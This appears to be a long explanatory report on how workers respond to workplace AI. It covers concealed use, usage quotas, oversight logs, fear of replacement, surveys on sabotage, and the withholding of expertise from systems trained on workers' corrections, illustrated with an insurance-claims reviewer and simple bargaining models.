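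Suppose an unofficial tool saves the claims reviewer two of her eight hours a day. If she tells her manager, the manager may raise her daily target from 200 claims to about 267. The insurer might do better if she spent one of the saved hours checking difficult drafts. But to suggest this, she would have to reveal that she has the time, and she risks having to fill it with more claims.

An employer could promise to share the gains, for example by letting a worker keep part of the time AI saves. In October 2026, Norway's government signed an agreement with eight employer and union organizations that calls for both workers and businesses to benefit from AI. Trattner notes that the agreement is a statement of intent and guarantees nobody a share of the savings.

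### Oversight of AI use that nobody knows about

If the reviewer uses a chatbot secretly, the insurer has no log of its answers. The insurer cannot audit the cases in which she agreed with the chatbot, or find her other affected claims when the chatbot turns out to misread a policy clause. The insurer may also count the chatbot's answers as her own judgment.

Suppose the insurer sends every large refusal to two reviewers, each of whom misses 20 percent of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of wrong refusals get past both. But if both secretly copy the same chatbot's answers, and the chatbot also misses 20 percent, then 20 percent get past both, even though the file records two human opinions.

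Employees probably understate how much they use AI, even in surveys. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40 percent lower than their reports of other people's use. The gap is an uncertain measure of underreporting, since people may overestimate how much their colleagues use AI.

The largest survey on hidden use is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It found that 57 percent of employees had used AI without being open about it, for example by presenting its work as their own. It also found that 66 percent had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global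 study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

These percentages include people who said they did such things "rarely". 24 percent said they rarely relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 42 percent said they did so sometimes or more often. Skipping a check is also sensible for some tasks, such as drafting a lunch invitation. The headline figures do not show whether people who hide their AI use check its output less than people who are open about it.

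People who hide their AI use may check its output carefully if they expect to answer for mistakes. Van Nuenen and colleagues found that people were much more protective of their ability to stand behind their work than of appearing to have put effort into it. One scientist checked every reference because the AI often invented quotations and experts would read the application. This part of the evidence is less reliable because the human coders' labels often differed from the language model's on which interviews raised the issue.

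Banning AI may not reveal hidden use. In the Melbourne survey, employees who said their employer had banned generative AI were the most likely to upload sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, at 67 percent, compared with 33 percent where there was no policy. Some employers may have banned AI because their staff were already doing this, so the comparison does not show that bans cause it.

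### Quotas, leaderboards and appraisals

Many employers have tried to get workers to use AI more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the online retail company Shopify called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. According to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), Amazon ranked employees by their use of tokens (the small units of text that AI companies charge for), and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews.

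The clearest evidence on quotas comes from a Chinese medical-device company. For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) obtained the full text of employees' queries to the company's internal AI assistant. In March 2025, the assistant's first month, fewer than 15 percent of employees tried it. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned them the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it.

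The quota got many people to try the assistant, including the 31 percent of employees who first used it in April. But among those who used it, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month, and 31 percent of them were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

In July, headquarters halved the quota. Some branches adopted the change at once, others later, and 15 kept the old quota for the rest of the year. Gong and colleagues compared the branches and estimated that the lower quota cut queries by 30 percent, with repeated or off-task queries making up about 90 percent of the reduction. Monthly sales rose by 7 percent among the sales employees whose results the researchers could see. The company did not assign branches at random, but sales had followed similar trends across branches before the change.

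Gong and colleagues measured the quality of employees' questions, not whether employees checked the answers. An employee who types a query only to meet a quota has no reason to read the reply, so some of the unchecked answers were probably harmless because nobody used them. The danger is greater when a quota covers finished work. For example, a rule that a minimum share of letters must keep the AI's wording would in effect limit how often employees could override it.

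Token targets also fail to measure careful reading, which uses no tokens. An engineer who spends the morning reading AI-written code can rank below a colleague who has AI agents rewrite the same program all night. Some checking does use tokens, for example when one model reviews another's code, but a token leaderboard counts tokens from useful and useless work equally.

By summer 2026 many companies were retreating from such targets, mainly because of cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). Landymore reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards and that Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. A limit removes the reason to waste tokens, but it could also discourage employees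 from spending them on a second model to check the first.

The closest evidence on checking comes from a company that set a target for output rather than for AI use. In June 2025, the technology chief of this mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. He and colleagues followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached the target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

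Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many changes. Automated reviews covered more of the changes than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. The extra code may have been good enough to need little comment, or the automated reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. Some faults may also not have been found yet.

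The study cannot separate the effect of the target from the effect of the tools. The number of changes stayed almost the same when the company announced the target, and rose as individual developers adopted AI. Even without a target, faster production would have put pressure on reviewers. But the target counted completed changes, so engineers got no credit towards it for spending longer reviewing someone else's code.

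### Who sees the log

The insurer needs a log of drafts and edits to audit approvals, confirm good catches and trace recurring faults. The reviewer's manager could use the same log to count how often she accepts the AI's answer. Almog's formula suggests that this count can do harm whether the manager wants it low or high. Suppose the AI is right 85 percent of the time. If the manager dislikes reliance, the reviewer keeps some of her own answers even when she is less than 85 percent sure of them. If the manager rewards reliance as much as a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy, the reviewer accepts the AI's answer unless she is more than 95 percent sure of her own. In both cases she is less accurate than she would be if the manager judged her only by whether her decisions were right.

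One solution is to limit who can see individual logs. An audit team could open them for complaints and for a random sample of claims, and tell the worker's manager only how accurate she was. The company could count AI use by department to plan its spending. Almog's unobserved group is some evidence for this approach. Those workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and they used the AI more and made fewer mistakes.

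The reviewer has to believe the limit is real, particularly if she thinks the company is looking for jobs to cut. A collective agreement could make the limit more credible than a memo from management would. Even then, she may hold back corrections if the company trains the AI on them.

Hiding a reviewer's approval rate from her manager also makes it harder to notice if she stops reading what she approves. When errors are rare, a small audit may find no mistakes even if she approves everything. Sentinel tasks, which contain planted errors, would expose her much faster because she would miss every one.

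The insurer could also ask reviewers what they checked instead of whether they used AI. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that disclosure rules should specify which parts of the work a person must do and who is entitled to see evidence of that work. Some employees already want this from each other. One respondent in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) did not mind colleagues using AI, but asked them to "be clear what & how much you validated".

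For a large claim, the reviewer might record that she compared the repair estimate with the photographs and found a $3,000 discrepancy. An auditor can verify that note against the file more easily than a ticked box marked "reviewed". But if the insurer sets a quota for these notes, she may start writing them for claims she has not checked.

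## How fear of replacement changes the way workers treat AI

Workers who hide their use of AI are often protecting their reputations. A worker who expects AI to take her job has more to lose, and it isn't obvious how she will respond. Suppose the claims reviewer believes the system will decide all routine claims within three years. She could avoid using it wherever possible, or she could read its drafts more carefully, because every error she finds is evidence that the insurer still needs her. She could also approve its drafts without complaint so that her manager sees her as adaptable, or try to make the system look worse than it is.

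### What each response would do to oversight

| Response | Errors caught | False alarms | Management's trust in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the system | None in drafts she never opens, though the AI cannot spoil the claims she decides by hand | Few | Barely tested, because she reports almost nothing |
| Scrutinizing it harder | More | Perhaps more, if she also objects to borderline drafts | Stays high if audits usually confirm her reports |
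| Complying quietly | Fewer | Few | Managers may take her silence as proof that the system works |
| Making it look bad | More or fewer | Many | Falls, for her honest colleagues too |

A reviewer who wants to discredit an AI system may report every real fault she finds. But she also has a reason to let some errors through if she can avoid the blame. An error that reaches a customer may embarrass the people who bought the software, which wouldn't happen if she quietly corrected it.

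Exaggerated complaints can also lead managers to ignore accurate ones. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are wrong. The first reports 16 real errors and raises 8 false alarms, so two-thirds of her reports are right. The second also reports 16 real errors but adds 64 complaints about correct drafts, so only a fifth of his are right. If investigating a report costs $40 and confirming an error saves $100, a report is worth investigating when it has more than a 40 percent chance of being right. The first reviewer's reports are well above that threshold. But if the manager can't tell which reviewer made each report, each has only a 31 percent chance of being right, and the manager may start ignoring all of them.

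The best response for a threatened worker depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. If 1 percent of drafts are wrong, a catch must be worth more than $125 to the reviewer to make careful checking worthwhile, the same threshold as under a catch bonus. If she thinks each catch helps her keep her job as much as $150 would, fear alone is enough to make her check. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, $150 is far too little, and 1,000 careful checks would probably give her at most one error to show her manager, so honest checking is a poor way to defend her job. If she thinks the insurer has already decided to let her go, neither keeping her job nor winning a promotion gives her a reason to check.

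### Who expects to be replaced

Gallup found in early 2026 that 18 percent of American employees thought AI or automation was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23 percent in organizations that had adopted AI. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026, and asked many of them how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent overall, 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who didn't.

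Among users, each extra ten hours a week with AI was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even when Hartley and colleagues compared people from similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. This difference is modest, since the median user spent only five hours a week with AI. Nearly half of the less worried users had AI help them write, compared with about a third of the more worried users, who were more likely to use it for tasks such as programming and mathematics.

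Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who use AI learn what it can do and conclude that it could do their job. Worry about being replaced could also lead workers to practise with AI to stay employable. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job postings in the more exposed occupations. Workers may therefore be too pessimistic, but their answers were about the next two years, so they could still be right.

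The best longitudinal evidence comes from the economist Christos Makridis, who analysed four waves of Gallup surveys of nearly 30,000 workers from 2023 to early 2026 (sample size from Dunham 2026, *AI is fueling job fears. Strong managers can ease them*). In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports that in most waves, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think their job was very likely to disappear within five years. Only 3 to 4 percent of all workers thought this.

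Good management weakened the link between frequent AI use and fear. The link was 6.8 percentage points smaller among workers who felt most respected at work, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt most strongly that their organization cared about their wellbeing. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), the working paper behind the article, reports a reduction of up to 9.0 points for the wellbeing measure, so the size of that reduction is uncertain. Good management made little difference to fear among people who rarely used AI.

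Makridis also followed the same people over time. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on engagement than when they had no such concern. That drop would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Their burnout was also 0.18 standard deviations higher, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job.

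Comparing people with themselves rules out the explanation that pessimists are both more fearful and less enthusiastic, but not the possibility that one event changed everything at once. For example, a company that announces a reorganization may make its employees use AI more, feel less respected and fear for their jobs in the same month. Makridis also didn't measure oversight, so it is a plausible inference, not a finding, that disengaged reviewers read drafts less carefully.

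Two smaller studies from China also did not examine whether people caught the AI's mistakes. *The innovation paradox in human-AI symbiosis* (Wang and Long, 2025) used data on 250 professionals, collected in two waves three months apart. It linked AI adoption to job insecurity and, through it, to less innovative behaviour, though the link was weaker among people who reshaped their own tasks. It also linked AI adoption to a stronger sense of duty to improve the organization, which could make someone more willing to report a fault. *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation* (Wu, 2026), a survey of 530 employees, linked AI use to more anxiety and, through it, to job insecurity and lower wellbeing.

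### Holding back and pretending

In the American surveys, the workers who most fear being replaced by AI tend to use it most, so fear does not simply drive people away from it. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, told the business magazine Fortune (2026) that he regularly uses AI to find health care resources for his patients and also thinks it could soon replace him. Fear may still reduce use, since someone like Segal might use AI even more if he felt secure.

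Many workers say fear of being replaced makes them less willing to use AI, but it is not the most common reason they give for avoiding it. Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, surveyed 1,005 American workers in June 2026, and 45 percent said that fear of becoming replaceable had made them less willing to use AI. When hesitant workers named their main barrier, 24 percent said they didn't trust the tool's output, 19 percent preferred their existing way of working and 18 percent were concerned about AI replacing them. When asked directly about fear, people may report a worry that many of them would not have put first. According to Fortune, job fear was also one of the less common reasons for not using AI in Gallup's poll.

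The Software Finder survey became widely known through Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, wrote that half of workers described themselves as "actively resisting" new AI tools. In the original report, that half includes people who chose "wait-and-see", were reluctant, or actively avoided the tools. Only 15 percent said they avoided a new AI tool unless they had to use it. Lichtenberg also presents the 45 percent as giving fear as their reason for holding back, although they were asked whether fear had made them less willing.

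The most common reaction to a new AI tool, at 36 percent, was to try it while still working the old way. Software Finder lists this as quiet resistance, but it can also be a way to check the tool. A reviewer who decides a claim the old way and then compares her decision with the AI's draft has an excellent chance of noticing an error.

Pretending to use AI is worse for oversight than just avoiding it, because the avoidance looks like compliance. In the same survey, 13 percent admitted making it look as though they were using AI while doing the task by hand. In a 2025 survey of 1,047 professionals by the recruitment firm Howdy.com, 16 percent had pretended to use AI, according to eWeek's *AI at Work*. If the claims reviewer pretended too, the insurer would see 200 claims apparently completed with AI and no complaints, and might credit the system for decisions it had no part in.

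Neither survey shows that fear of replacement caused workers to pretend to use AI. Many employers expect or require workers to use it, which gives even a secure employee a reason to pretend. In the Software Finder survey, 24 percent said they would be uncomfortable telling their manager they would rather not use a new AI tool. If workers can't openly refuse a tool, their managers are less likely to hear what is wrong with it.

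### What counts as sabotage

Between December 2025 and January 2026, Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Twenty-nine percent of the employees, and 44 percent of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer's examples of sabotage are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI.

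Two of those three examples involve using more AI than the employer allows. A worker who pastes a contract into her own chatbot may create a serious security problem, but she isn't trying to make AI fail. Workers also seem to disagree about whether this is sabotage. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35 percent of employees had entered proprietary information into public tools, but 29 percent admitted to sabotage of any kind, so at least 6 percent had done something on Writer's list without counting it as sabotage.

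The previous year's survey covered 800 employees and 800 executives. According to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025), 27 percent had put company information into an unapproved tool, 20 percent were using tools their employer did not permit and 16 percent had known of an AI security leak without reporting it. About one in ten reported tampering with performance metrics to make AI look worse, deliberately producing poor output, refusing to use AI or refusing training. Only the tampering and the deliberately poor output clearly match the prediction that threatened workers will make AI look bad.

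Fear explains only part of even this broad category. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 30 percent of the self-described saboteurs in the 2026 survey said they feared AI would take their job. That is about 104 people, or just under 9 percent of the employees surveyed. Security concerned 28 percent of the saboteurs, 26 percent felt that AI diminished their value or creativity, and 26 percent blamed a poorly executed company strategy. The shares total more than 100 percent because some people gave several reasons. Most of the saboteurs did not mention fear of losing their job, although the article's headline attributes the sabotage to fear.

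The survey covered only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it excludes anyone who avoided it completely. The answers are self-reported, so some people may have hidden what they did, while others may have accepted a dramatic description of a minor breach. Writer also has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers its product as a remedy for the disorder the survey describes.

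The executives' answers may be better evidence of the incentives workers face. Sixty percent said they planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI, and 77 percent said that people who refused to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. Yet only 27 percent of employees thought that refusing to use AI could get them fired, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*. The executives and employees may not have worked for the same companies, so these figures don't prove that workers underestimate the risk of being fired. But if more workers came to believe the threat, they would have more reason to comply quietly instead of refusing openly.

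### Whether threatened workers look harder for errors

The evidence that fear of replacement makes workers scrutinize AI more closely is mostly indirect. Dan Adika, who sells AI software to companies, told Fortune in April 2026 that employees who resist AI take pride in their work and keep pointing out the AI's flaws. His description could apply equally to workers defending their jobs and to experts given a bad tool.

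The strongest related experiment is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which studied 2,784 Americans recruited online. Participants first answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. A week later, they reviewed ten AI suggestions for carbon dioxide figures taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to supply the correct figure when they flagged an error, and whether good performance earned a bonus.

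People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably. They were also more accurate overall, so they cannot have caught errors mainly by rejecting every suggestion. People who favoured automation accepted too many wrong suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics such as age and sex, and the bonus had no consistent effect.

Workers who fear being replaced by AI may not check its work more carefully, because fear of replacement is different from scepticism about AI, and fearful workers may even be less sceptical. Someone who thinks AI is incompetent has little reason to expect it to take her job, unless she also thinks her employer is too careless to notice. Hartley and colleagues found more fear among people who had AI do technical work at the core of their jobs. These people may have been impressed by what they saw, and in the study by Beck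 and colleagues, the people most impressed by AI missed the most errors. However, Beck and colleagues did not assign people their attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful in general.

Dislike of AI can also produce false alarms. In an experiment described by Brookings, people judged identical advertising slogans more harshly when they were labeled as AI-written. The label also made people want to put less effort into the task. If a reviewer who fears replacement reacts the same way, she may complain more about the system's letters while reading them less carefully. However, the participants were judging short slogans, and the label posed no direct threat to their jobs.

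### Experiments that threaten people's jobs

The cleanest test would randomly tell some workers that an AI will replace them and others that it will assist them, then count the errors and false alarms in each group. No one appears to have run this experiment yet, though researchers have done each part separately.

Some studies have varied the threat of automation without measuring oversight. In a series described by PsyPost, people who read about the threat emphasized their creativity more than their technical or social skills. Science and engineering students who read about it became more likely to choose creativity training over technical training. Graphic designers were more interested in creative courses when they heard that automation threatened their field than when they heard about competition from foreign workers. A claims reviewer who responds this way might put her effort into work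 that she thinks AI can't do, and see little future in checking drafts.

Almog's experiment measured how much freelancers relied on AI when a second job was at stake, but they were competing for that job with other people, not with the AI.

In 2002, Tahira Probst came closer to threatening people's jobs by simulating layoffs in a laboratory. Participants who faced layoffs broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work than those with secure positions (Probst, 2004). In an earlier survey that she and her colleagues conducted of 237 workers at two poultry-processing plants, those who feared being laid off paid less attention to safety and had more injuries and accidents (ABC News, *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury*, 2001).

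Probst's results suggest that workers who fear replacement will quietly comply rather than scrutinise AI more closely, since her threatened participants cut corners instead of becoming more careful. But those participants weren't competing with a machine. A reviewer who fears replacement by AI may gain much more from finding faults in it than someone who fears an ordinary layoff gains from finding faults in the equipment. She may therefore be more vigilant than Probst's participants, and more inclined to exaggerate.

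Researchers could also reduce fear instead of creating it, which would be kinder than telling employees that they are about to lose their jobs. For *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and gave a random group scientific information about how automation was likely to affect jobs. The information reduced their concerns, although the effect depended on their prior beliefs. They measured beliefs, but a later study could also give participants AI drafts with known errors and test whether reassured people review them differently. An employer that introduces job guarantees in some departments before others could run a similar test with its own staff.

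### Telling a justified refusal from self-protection

A worker who won't use an AI tool may have found that it wastes her time. Fortune reported in August 2026 on a software company's survey of 2,037 American workers, in which 90 percent felt confident using AI but only 24.6 percent said it worked on the first try. Half had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. An employee who refuses a tool because it might leak customers' medical records is protecting both the customers and her employer, even if a survey counts her refusal as sabotage.

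The two motives often occur together, and a self-interested complaint can still be true. Suppose the claims reviewer refuses to use the system for burst-pipe claims because it misreads photographed invoices. She may be delighted to have found the fault because it makes her harder to replace, but the insurer still needs to repair it. An auditor can check whether she is right by opening 20 of these claims, without asking why she complained.

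The pattern of her refusals is a clue to her motive. If she uses the system for windscreen claims, where it works well, and avoids it only for burst pipes, she is probably responding to its quality. If she rejects it equally for both, she may be protecting herself or may not have learned where it is reliable.

The insurer can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If it fixes the invoice problem and she starts using the system for burst pipes, the tool was probably the obstacle. If it instead leaves the system alone and guarantees her job for three years, and her objections disappear, fear probably played a part. A guarantee could also lead to more complaints, because a reviewer who had been approving bad drafts to look adaptable might feel safe enough to report them. A manager who expected the guarantee to stop the complaints could mistake this for ingratitude.

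The share of a reviewer's complaints that turn out to be right becomes a misleading test as the AI improves. The honest reviewer caught 16 of 20 errors in 1,000 drafts and raised 8 false alarms. If the system's error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent and she works exactly as before, she will catch about 0.8 errors per 1,000 drafts and still raise about 8 false alarms. Only one in eleven of her complaints will then be right, a lower share than for the colleague who was trying to discredit the old system.

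It is fairer to measure her false alarms as a share of correct drafts, because that share stays below 1 percent in both cases, while her colleague's is more than 6 percent. The insurer can estimate the share by adding drafts known to be correct to her queue, alongside sentinel tasks that show how many errors she catches. A reviewer who quietly complies will miss most of the sentinels, and one who exaggerates will object to many of the correct drafts. The test cannot distinguish an exaggerating reviewer from an overcautious one, but both need to hear which of their objections were wrong.

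## Withholding expertise and corrections from a system that learns

A reviewer who corrects an error in an AI system's draft letter about a claim may also be teaching the system to do her job. To avoid that, she can fix the letter but leave the explanation box blank, or settle the matter with the customer by phone so that nothing is logged. This is *knowledge withholding*, or holding back expertise, documentation or corrections that an employer could use to train AI. The customer may still get the right decision, but the system can repeat the mistake on later claims.

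### How one correction becomes part of the next system

Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, follow one correction through a hypothetical customer-support department. A worker rejects an AI assistant's reply to a customer and writes a new one that grants an approved hardship exception. The software logs both replies and the worker's name. A quality team reviews the exchange and saves it as an exemplar, a sample answer that the assistant can look up when a similar case arrives. The assistant can then draw on the worker's judgment without being retrained.

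The two replies also form a preference pair, a training example that shows which of two answers is better. The company can use many such pairs to tune an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a large model behaves. It can then build the adapter into the next version of the assistant. Each step makes the correction harder to trace or remove.

| Stage | Can the company tell whose correction it was? | Can it remove the correction? |
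|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Usually, if the log records names | Yes, if it can find every copy |
| Exemplar and preference pair | Only if someone recorded the source | Less easily once it is mixed with other material |
| Tuned adapter | Only roughly, with the help of training records | Only by deleting the whole adapter or retraining it |
| Successor system | Hardly, without records of every earlier step | Deleting the original may change nothing |

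All of these steps use established techniques, but Ekelhart and colleagues did not observe a real correction passing through them. Their example mainly helps explain why ordinary data rules may not reassure workers. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days still keeps any model it tuned on them in the second week. The EU's right to data portability covers personal data that a person has provided, but not what a company has inferred or derived from it. If the worker resigns, she keeps her skill but loses access to the prompts and examples she wrote, which the company continues to use.

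They propose that companies record who contributed each item and what became of it as each step happens, because reconstructing this history years later is much harder. Such records would let an insurer keep a promise to leave a reviewer's edits out of training, but would not require it to make that promise.

### What withholding does to oversight

Some ways the claims reviewer can withhold her knowledge do much more harm than others. If she approves a wrong draft to avoid teaching the system, she harms a customer. If she corrects the draft without saying why, the customer is fine, but the insurer gets an edit that is hard to learn from. She could also correct the draft but give a misleading reason, which might make the system worse. Sentinel tasks would expose only the first kind, since she corrects the draft in the other two.

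Training a system on reviewers' edits can also discourage them from overriding it. In the earlier example with shared blame and a written justification, the reviewer had to be 84 percent sure before she changed a draft. If she thinks each edit costs her another $10 because it teaches the system, she has to be 92 percent sure.

For most edits, $10 is probably far too much. One changed letter among hundreds of thousands barely alters what a model learns, and her colleagues are making similar edits anyway. A written guide to how she spots inflated repair estimates could teach the system much more. Self-interest alone should therefore lead workers to hold back documentation and explanations well before they stop correcting drafts. But a reviewer who doesn't know how the insurer uses her edits may overestimate how much expertise each one gives away.

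### Two videos about AI at work

The best-known experiment on this subject tests what workers do when they learn that records of their work can train AI. For *Labor as Capital* (2025), Cullen, Li and Li recruited 1,039 full-time American workers in early 2025 through Prolific, an online survey platform. More than 80 percent said they had skills, such as dealing with clients or managing projects, that their employer's documents did not capture.

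Each participant watched one of two animated videos, about two minutes long. Both showed AI handling customer service, expense reports and presentations, and both told viewers that AI might replicate some of their tasks. Only one explained that AI could learn these tasks from recordings of people doing them. Because both videos raised the general threat of automation, comparing the two groups shows the effect of learning where AI's skills come from.

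The workers who saw the explanation were less willing to share what they knew. Cullen and colleagues built an index of workers' refusals to do five things: give a recorded demonstration, document work in detail, accept more monitoring, share work-related personal messages and share personal AI prompts. The index was 35 percent higher in the group that saw the explanation, though only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own at the 5 percent level. These workers were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance.

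The video also made workers slightly more likely to accept a pay cut in return for protection, by 10 percent for a ban on monitoring individual work or storing data about it and by 3 percent for a ban on AI that automates core parts of the job.

Most of these outcomes are stated intentions. Workers can safely tell a researcher that they would refuse to document their work, but they might lose a promotion if they told their manager. The participants had also just watched a video about the use of their data and may have guessed what the researchers expected.

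The experiment also measured something closer to real behaviour by asking about the participants' other job, answering surveys. Workers who had seen the explanation were about 3 percent less willing to let the researchers train an AI on their answers, an effect that was only marginally significant. They also asked for $13 more to take a long follow-up survey designed for training AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference was only $4 when the researchers reminded participants that other people might do it for less.

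A newer version of the study has a much clearer result. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 Prolific participants could sell their past survey answers for AI training for a $10 bonus. Of those who saw a video explaining that AI could learn from such records, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of those who saw an equivalent video without that explanation. This is good evidence that some workers will give up real income to avoid training an AI that could do their work.

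This is weaker evidence about employees. Survey takers can turn down an offer and still take the next survey, but a claims reviewer who openly refuses her manager may have to find another job. She may also be able to withhold expertise without refusing, by writing shorter explanations. According to CIRHR's *Labor as Capital* (2026), a seminar announcement from the University of Toronto, workers in the study believe they have substantial flexibility in how much they withhold, though no one checked whether they were right.

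### Why withholding can hurt both sides

Cullen and colleagues also built a two-period model. In each period, an employer and its workers agree on pay, and then the workers decide how much of their knowledge to use where the employer can record it. The employer cannot tell how much a worker knows, so it cannot write a contract that demands all of it. What workers reveal in the first period determines how good the AI is in the second. Neither side can commit in advance to second-period pay.

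Suppose that a worker produces 100 in each period when she uses all her knowledge, and that she and her employer split equally whatever they gain by working together. The AI can produce 60 percent of what she revealed in the first period.

| Situation | Her pay, period 1 | Her pay, period 2 | Her total | Employer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| She shares everything, unaware of the AI | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
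| She withholds half, as the employer expects | 25 | 35 | 60 | 90 |

If she shares everything, her employer can produce 60 without her in the second period. Hiring her adds only 40, so she gets 20. She keeps her job throughout but loses 30 in pay.

If she withholds half, she produces only 50 in the first period, and the AI can produce only 30 in the second. She then adds 70 and is paid 35. She ends up with less than if she had shared everything in ignorance, but promising to share would not help. Once she and her employer have settled her first-period pay, withholding raises her later pay from 20 to 35, so she would break the promise. Her employer anticipates this and offers less from the start.

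In this example the AI never outperforms the worker, so it adds nothing to output and only weakens her position. Both sides would therefore gain if the employer made a binding promise not to train on her work, and each would get 100. The promise has to be binding because an employer that had already recorded everything could earn 130 by breaking it.

For simplicity, the example sets first-period pay at half of that period's output. In the paper's full bargaining model, a lone worker could demand extra pay in the first period, because the employer could not build the AI without her. If she still withheld half, each side would get 75, which is again worse than 100. If she could withhold everything at no cost, she would reveal nothing in the first period and each side would get 50. But if workers find it hard to withhold, an employer can still gain by training on their work.

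Another assumption of the model is that withheld knowledge can't be used in current work. But the claims reviewer may be able to correct a letter perfectly without sharing her reasoning. The insurer then loses little immediately and may not notice the loss until the system repeats the mistake.

### Selling data alone or together

American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work produces. In the experiment, about two-thirds of the workers who had learned how AI uses such data liked the idea of owning their own data and being able to sell it. Only 46 percent liked collective ownership, in which workers in the same role decide together, and the same share liked a ban on using work data for AI. Most would not take a pay cut for any policy they supported.

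In the model, individual ownership of data solves withholding because a worker can charge for what she reveals. But it can still leave her worse off than if AI did not exist. Suppose an insurer employs three equally skilled reviewers, and the AI needs to learn from only one of them. If one reviewer refuses to sell her data, the insurer can train the same AI on a colleague's, so she can charge nothing for hers. She still competes with an AI that produces 60 when she negotiates her second-period pay.

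Each reviewer who sells their expertise makes the others easier to replace and doesn't have to compensate them for it. Cullen and colleagues prove that with at least three such reviewers, all of them end up worse off, even if workers can claim the whole gain from their employment.

Under collective ownership, the reviewers negotiate as a group over their pay and data. If the talks fail, the insurer has no reviewers and no AI trained on their work. The table compares the arrangements for the AI that produces 60 and for a better one that produces 150, with gains again split equally. Each pair of figures shows one reviewer's total, then the insurer's total from her position.

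| Arrangement | AI produces 60: reviewer, insurer | AI produces 150: reviewer, insurer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Each reviewer owns her data | 70, 130 | 50, 200 |
| Reviewers own their data together | 100, 100 | 125, 125 |

With the better AI, a reviewer who owns only her own data earns nothing in the second period, because the insurer can produce 150 without her. If the reviewers own their data collectively, they share the gain, and the insurer still does better than it would without AI. A ban on training would protect the reviewers' pay but give up the extra output.

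This result depends on the employer being unable to use the data after talks fail. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that companies cannot reliably remove one person's contribution from a trained model, so an individual right to withdraw data may be unenforceable after training. A collective right is more practical here because, if the insurer keeps everything it learned from its reviewers in one adapter, it can delete the adapter, provided it has not already transferred what the adapter learned to another model.

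The reviewers' veto is also worth less if the insurer can buy a similar AI elsewhere. If a software company has trained one on claims staff at other insurers, and it also produces 60, the reviewers' second-period pay falls back to 20 however united they are. Industry-wide bargaining might prevent this, but it is much harder to organize than bargaining within one company.

The model also leaves out conflict among the workers. An employer may want data mainly from its best workers, as with the support assistant trained on top performers' conversations, and those workers may prefer to sell their data on their own. The model also treats an AI and a worker as alternatives, so the AI never makes a worker more productive. It therefore leaves out the incentive a reviewer has to teach a system that improves the reviewer's own work.

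### Training a copy of oneself

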